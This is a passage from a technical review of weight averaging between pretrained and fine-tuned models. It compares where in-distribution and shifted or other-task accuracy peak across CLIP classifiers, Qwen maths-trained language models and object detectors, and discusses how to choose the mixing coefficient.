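DaWin gains about three points on shifted data and loses up to 0.4 points on ImageNet. Oh and colleagues report that DaWin beats the whole curve of fixed mixtures for all three models. These scores aren't directly comparable with VRF's, because Oh and colleagues used better fine-tuned models.

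A control experiment with ViT-B/32 gave each image a random α, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. This scored 54.1% on shifted data, almost as much as DaWin's 54.4%. The fixed α in the comparison was 0.8, which suggests that nearly all of the shifted gain can come from using smaller values of α, regardless of which images get them. The random values did worse on ImageNet, scoring 77.5% against DaWin's 78.7%. The entropy rule therefore mainly limits the ImageNet loss that a smaller α would otherwise cause.

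That benefit depends on first calibrating both models on in-distribution data, as DaWin does. Without this step, ImageNet accuracy fell to 76.6%, lower than with random mixtures. The rule also works poorly when a model is confidently wrong, as the fine-tuned model often is on ImageNet-A, where entropy only weakly predicted the better mixture.

Uncertainty does contain information about individual images. Using only the less uncertain of the two ViT-B/32 models for each image gave 52.9% accuracy on shifted data, while we calculate that using the better model for each whole test set would give 50.7%. But an ordinary average already uses much of this information, because when the models disagree, the average tends to agree with the more confident one, even when α is fixed. This may be why DaWin's accuracy of 54.4% doesn't beat the 55.0% from the best fixed α for each test set.

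### Changing the fine-tuned model instead

Better fine-tuning can achieve a similar result with a single network and no choice of α. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) proposed DiVE, which preserves the distances between CLIP's feature vectors. During fine-tuning, DiVE also processes captioned images from another dataset and compares their vectors with the original model's. A penalty pushes all these vectors to move by the same amount in the same direction. If they did so exactly, the distances between them wouldn't change.

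With ViT-B/16, DiVE scored 82.5% on ImageNet and 63.2% on shifted data. The weight average of the ordinary models above peaks at 82.5% and 63.5%, but at different values of α, whereas a single DiVE network comes close to both peaks. The comparison is approximate because the zero-shot models' shifted scores differ slightly (58.7% here and 58.4% in Zhu's tests). DiVE also needs extra data. Its shifted accuracy was 59.5% without the penalty, 60.6% with 8,000 captioned images and 63.2% with three million.

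Suzuki's comparison is also relevant to the cause of the gap. ARF, which trains on captioned web images alongside ImageNet, scored 75.6% on ImageNet-R, while the method it builds on scored 71.5% without them. Replaying old images during fine-tuning gave no such benefit in the earlier test, but that test's shifted data closely resembled the fine-tuning data. ARF's result is some evidence that fine-tuning makes CLIP forget how to classify drawings, but training on varied images could also help by discouraging a model from relying on cues that work only on ImageNet.

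A better fine-tuned model makes the choice of α less important. But if DiVE's model were averaged with the zero-shot model, accuracy on in-distribution and shifted data could still peak at different values of α.

### Choosing α in practice

Anyone using a single weight average has to pick α, usually without labelled shifted data. The most common method in these papers is to choose the α that gives the highest accuracy on held-out in-distribution data, but this α tends to be too large for shifted data.

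The same problem can affect any setting that controls how far the model moves from its pretrained state. Zhu and colleagues choose VRF's constants on in-distribution data, and Suzuki and colleagues choose the strength of DiVE's penalty the same way. A penalty chosen on in-distribution data may be weaker than one chosen on shifted data.

It can also make new methods look better than they are. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods and reports that weight averaging scores 82.5% on ImageNet and an average of 66.6% over ImageNetV2, Sketch and ImageNet-R. These scores match those that Zhu and colleagues got by choosing α on in-distribution data. In their sweep, α = 0.5 averages 68.5% on the same three sets, with 81.7% on ImageNet. A new method that averaged 67.5% on those sets would appear to beat weight averaging, although weight averaging with the smaller α scores higher.

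A fixed α = 0.5 avoids this bias and is a good compromise when averaging the weights of CLIP models. It's less suitable for averaging probabilities, where 0.5 is already the ImageNet peak for ViT-B/16. It can also fail badly if the zero-shot model can't do the task, as on the Camelyon tissue images. Checking accuracy on in-distribution data would reveal that failure, although it can't show which α gives the highest accuracy on shifted data.

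Choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks targets the right peak if future data resemble them. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* tries ten values and picks the one that maximises the model's smallest lead over two rival models across all benchmarks. On Fashion200k, a set of 2,000 product searches, the final model finds 28.6% of the relevant products in its top ten results, compared with 28.3% for the closest rival. A lead this small could partly come from overfitting α to the benchmarks. Testing the chosen model on new searches would show whether the lead is real.

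Without shifted data, a reasonable compromise is to choose the smallest α whose in-distribution accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best (this is our suggestion, not one from the papers). In Zhu's ViT-B/16 sweep, a tolerance of 0.1 points selects α = 0.6, which improves shifted accuracy by 1.3 points over α = 0.7, and a tolerance of one point selects α = 0.5, which improves it by 2.4 points. On Camelyon, where even an equal mixture is far less accurate, the same rule would select a model close to the fine-tuned one. The rule can't locate the peak in shifted accuracy, but it limits how much in-distribution accuracy we lose by moving towards it.

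## Language models and an object detector

Most of the sweeps so far come from image classifiers, and most of those from CLIP. Researchers have recently run similar sweeps on language models and on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and name them. The results mostly fit the usual order of the peaks, but they are weaker evidence about the cause of that order because most of them test the model on a different task rather than on shifted inputs for the same task.

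### Shifted inputs and other tasks

For a model fine-tuned on photographs, a sketch of a dog is a shifted input. The task is still to name the animal, so a model that gets better at recognising dogs in photographs should also get better at recognising them in sketches.

Answering history questions is a different task from solving maths problems, which contain almost no information about history, so there is little reason to expect fine-tuning on maths to improve history accuracy. The pretrained weights are probably close to the best on the path, and a large change in any direction is likely to lower accuracy. History accuracy should therefore peak near α = 0, as accuracy on the pretraining task does in the theory by Hao and colleagues.

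An early peak on another task therefore mainly measures forgetting. It could appear even if fine-tuning had learned only stable features of its own task. An early peak on sketches is better evidence that fine-tuning learned unstable cues, although distorted features can also cause one. Papers on language models often call other tasks "out-of-distribution" too, so we can't tell from the label alone which kind of test they ran.

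### Five language models trained on maths

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five pretrained language models from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. They compared several training methods, including these two:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce written solutions, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
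- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** has the model write its own solutions. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

Maths accuracy is an average over five problem sets, four of them from competitions. Accuracy on other tasks is an average over seven tests of common sense, science, general knowledge, instruction following and reasoning. The table shows the change from the pretrained model, in percentage points, for four of the five models.

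| Model | SFT: maths | SFT: other tasks | RLVR: maths | RLVR: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.4 | −1.0 | +5.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.8 | −4.5 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.9 | −2.9 | +10.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.0 | −2.8 | +14.1 | +0.8 |

The researchers then multiplied each trained model's weight change by α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Values above 1 continue past the trained model in the same direction, so the pretrained weights have a negative coefficient in the mixture.

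Their plots mark "sweet spots", the values of α at which both accuracies are higher than at α = 1. They mark these only for runs in which training improved maths accuracy, which probably excludes SFT on the smallest model. Every sweet spot is below 1 for SFT (between 0.2 and 0.8 on this grid) and above 1 for RLVR (between 1.2 and 2).

If each curve has a single peak, SFT's sweet spot below 1 implies that both peaks are below 1, so SFT went too far for both maths and the other tasks. RLVR's sweet spot above 1 likewise implies that both peaks are above 1, so RLVR stopped too soon for both. But a sweet spot isn't itself a peak, so it doesn't show which of the two curves peaks first.

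We can infer the likely order for SFT from the endpoints. When g is positive, the parabola formula puts the peak above 0.5 if training raises accuracy and below 0.5 if training lowers it. SFT raised maths accuracy and lowered accuracy on other tasks in the three larger models, so the peaks are probably in the usual order.

For RLVR, the order of the peaks is unclear because both accuracies rose. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on other tasks rose by only 0.7 points, so the formula puts the peak for those tasks above 1 only if g is below about 0.2 points. The curve would then be almost a straight line, and the position of its peak would mean little. Noise could also create some of the sweet spots, since any improvement counts as one. Solving one more problem in a set of 30 adds 0.7 points to the maths average.

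### Why does RLVR leave more room?

Accuracy on other tasks stayed close to the pretrained model's along the RLVR path, even for α above 1, but fell faster along the SFT path.

Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high for SFT as for RLVR. If RLVR moved the weights less, doubling its change still gives a fairly small change. Xu and colleagues warn that learning rates and training progress can affect where the sweet spots lie.

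The direction of the weight change seems to matter too. The researchers measured how much training altered each model's next-token probabilities on maths and other tasks. For small weight changes, both measures grow with the square of the distance, so their ratio shouldn't depend on that distance. The change on other tasks was 0.34 to 0.43 times the change on maths for SFT, but only 0.07 to 0.11 times for RLVR. Real weight changes aren't infinitesimal, so the ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of the learning rate, but the difference between SFT and RLVR is large.

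It may also explain the wider range. For Qwen3-4B, the measure on other tasks was 2.87 after SFT and 0.30 after RLVR. We estimate that doubling the RLVR weight change would raise the RLVR value about fourfold, to 1.2, which is still less than half the SFT value.

Earlier exposure to the test tasks can't by itself explain the difference between the methods, since both start from the same pretrained model. But exposure gives the model abilities that training can damage, and SFT seems to damage them more. This is what we would expect if early peaks on other tasks come from forgetting.

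SFT also taught the models a habit that resembles a dataset-specific cue. In the training data, 99.5% of the written solutions begin with "Okay" or "Alright". Two of the SFT models began all 256 of their sampled answers with one of these words, while the corresponding RLVR models never did. RLVR depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it doesn't directly encourage such habits.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this habit by using each SFT model as a teacher. A fresh copy of the pretrained model wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on each token. Removing the feedback on the first token raised maths accuracy by 3.4 points on average, but changed accuracy on other tasks by at most 0.5 points in any model. The habit interfered with learning maths but doesn't explain the forgetting, though other habits from the written solutions might.

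Differences between the two models' errors can't easily explain a peak at α above 1. When two models correct each other's mistakes, the best mixture gives both a positive weight. In the formula for two noisy predictors, the best α exceeds 1 only if the covariance of the errors is larger than the trained model's error variance. The two models then make much the same mistakes, but the trained model's are smaller, and moving further in the same direction shrinks them again. This pattern fits a training run that stopped too early better than it fits two models with complementary strengths.

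The sweep doesn't test mismatched confidence, because its results are accuracies and not measures of calibration.

### Medicine and maths

RLVR doesn't always preserve other abilities. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on either maths or medical questions and tested its general ability on instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. RLVR on medical questions lowered general accuracy by 3.8 points without improving medical accuracy, while RLVR on maths questions improved both general and maths accuracy.

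They also trained a model with "orthogonal fine-tuning", a form of SFT that rotates the weight matrices instead of adding to them, and tried weaker versions of it by reducing the rotation. As with α, a strength of 0 is the pretrained model and 1 is the fully tuned one, but the path between them is curved.

| Strength | Maths | General, after maths | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
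| 0 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| 0.4 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 46.9 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

For medicine, the peaks are in the usual order, with medical accuracy highest at 0.8 and general accuracy highest at 0.4, but medical accuracy differs by only 0.3 points between those two strengths. For maths, both accuracies are highest at 0.4, though this tie may be due to the few strengths tested. At another point on the same path, the maths model scored 45.8% on maths, which is lower than at 0.4, and 48.6% on general tasks, which is higher.

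The gap on medicine may also depend on using one strength for the whole network. The later layers had often rotated much more than the early ones. When Huang and colleagues reduced each layer's rotation to match the average of the first five layers, the model scored 50.0% on medicine and 47.6% on general tasks, both higher than at a uniform strength of 0.8.

An ordinary weight average did worse. With a share of 0.3 for the tuned weights, the maths model scored 43.9% on general tasks, below both the pretrained model (47.0%) and the tuned one (44.4%). No curve in the ImageNet sweeps dipped below both of its endpoints. So the shape of the curve can depend on how we combine the two models, as well as on the models themselves.

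A fall in general accuracy may not be entirely due to forgetting either. When Huang and colleagues tuned all the weights on maths with SFT, general accuracy fell from 47.0% to 34.2%. Almost two thirds of that drop came from the factual questions, where accuracy fell from 26.4% to 2.1%. The model may have lost some facts, but after training on long worked solutions it may also have stopped giving short answers that the scoring accepts.

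### A gap without any shift

Two measures of accuracy can peak at different mixing proportions even when both are computed on the same problems. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of two models from a single fine-tuning run, one saved after the first pass through the data and one saved later. The pretrained model isn't part of the mixture.

The paper scores each model on Pass@1, which measures how often a single answer is right, and Pass@K, which measures how often at least one of K sampled answers is right. The later model has the higher Pass@1 and the earlier model has the higher Pass@K, but a middle range of mixtures beats both models on both measures.

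Δ from the early to the late model is positive for Pass@1 and negative for Pass@K. If g is positive for both, the parabola formula puts the Pass@K peak closer to the early model than the Pass@1 peak. The same kind of gap would then occur without shifted inputs or a second task, so it seems to require only two scores that training changes by different amounts.

### Boxes around objects the detector no longer names

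In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained object detectors on narrow sets of 247 images. They measured in-domain accuracy with mean average precision, a score out of 100 that requires the detector to both box an object and name it correctly.

They also measured "coverage" on 21,861 objects in ordinary photographs, all from classes missing from the fine-tuning labels. An object is covered if at least one of the detector's 300 best boxes overlaps the object's own box enough, whatever name the detector gives it. In the figures below, the overlap must be at least half of the two boxes' combined area.

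Fine-tuning lowered coverage in all four detectors in the main comparison. YOLOX's coverage fell from 92.1% to 82.3% after tuning on the tabletop-22 image set, and to 74.1% after tuning on cardd-22. Only OWLv2 could still be scored on naming these objects. It could still find most of them after fine-tuning, with coverage falling from 98.0% to 78.0%, but it had largely lost the ability to name them, and its average precision on them fell from 55.6 to 7.2.

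The images, classes and measure all differ from those in the fine-tuning task, so this is closer to testing another task than shifted inputs. Pretraining had also covered these classes, so the detectors could forget them. On a broader set of categories, Bui and colleagues found that coverage fell by 2.8 to 9.3 points for 61 categories that the pretrained detectors had learned and rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points for 691 that they had not.

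This pattern points to forgetting, because a cue that fails on ordinary photographs should have harmed both groups. It also suggests that the early peak could disappear for unfamiliar objects. If g is positive, the parabola formula puts the peak for the 691 categories above 0.5. Sweeping α separately for the two groups would test this prediction.

The fine-tuning images contain unlabeled objects, which training treats as background, so a detector may learn to ignore them. Bui and colleagues also tested this directly by removing that training signal wherever the pretrained detector was fairly confident that there was an object. This recovered only 5% to 16% of the lost coverage, or up to 23% when they did it in both stages of a two-stage detector, so most of the loss must have another cause.

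### Mixing the detectors

Three of the detectors have full sweeps on both image sets. Bui and colleagues use α for the pretrained model's share, whereas this report gives the fine-tuned model's share, so their 0.25 appears below as 0.75. They also averaged the normalisation statistics, which a network uses to rescale its internal signals. Layers whose size depends on the number of classes kept their fine-tuned weights throughout.

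Reducing α from 1 to 0.75 raised coverage in all six cases and lowered in-domain accuracy by at most 2.5 points. For YOLOX, we calculate that this change recovered about 10 of the 18 points of coverage lost on cardd-22 and about 6 of the 10 lost on tabletop-22. The normalisation statistics accounted for about a third of the recovery on cardd-22 and over half on tabletop-22, so averaging the trained weights alone would have recovered less coverage.

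Closer to the pretrained model, in-domain accuracy collapses:

| α | YOLOX on tabletop-22 | RF-DETR on cardd-22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.50 | 66.6 | 12.0 |
| 0.25 | 24.2 | 0.2 |

To check whether 0.75 would suit a new detector or image set, the researchers left out each of the six cases in turn. From the other five, they chose the α that raised coverage most on average while lowering in-domain accuracy by no more than one point on average. The chosen α was always between 0.73 and 0.75. It improved coverage on every left-out case, and the gain was within 0.25 points of the best possible under the same limit.

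The choices agree so well partly because accuracy starts to fall steeply at a similar α in all six cases, and partly because any two of the five-case groups have four cases in common.

This α depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Allowing a loss of a quarter of a point gives an average α of 0.848, and allowing five points gives 0.643 (0.152 and 0.357 in the paper's own terms). These values lie in the trade-off interval between the in-domain peak and the coverage peak, and none of them is itself a peak.

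Still, two such values limit where the peaks can be. Average in-domain accuracy is lower at 0.848 than at 1, so if the curve has a single peak, it lies above 0.848. Average coverage is still improving as the value falls to 0.643, so its peak is there or closer to the pretrained model. From this we infer that the two peaks are at least 0.2 apart on average.

The parabola fits the in-domain curve poorly. If accuracy followed a parabola with its peak at α = 1, the loss would grow with the square of the distance from 1, so allowing twenty times the loss would let us move about 4.5 times as far. Here we could move only 2.3 times as far. In-domain accuracy falls much faster than a parabola once the pretrained detector's share becomes large, because that detector is so poor at the new task.
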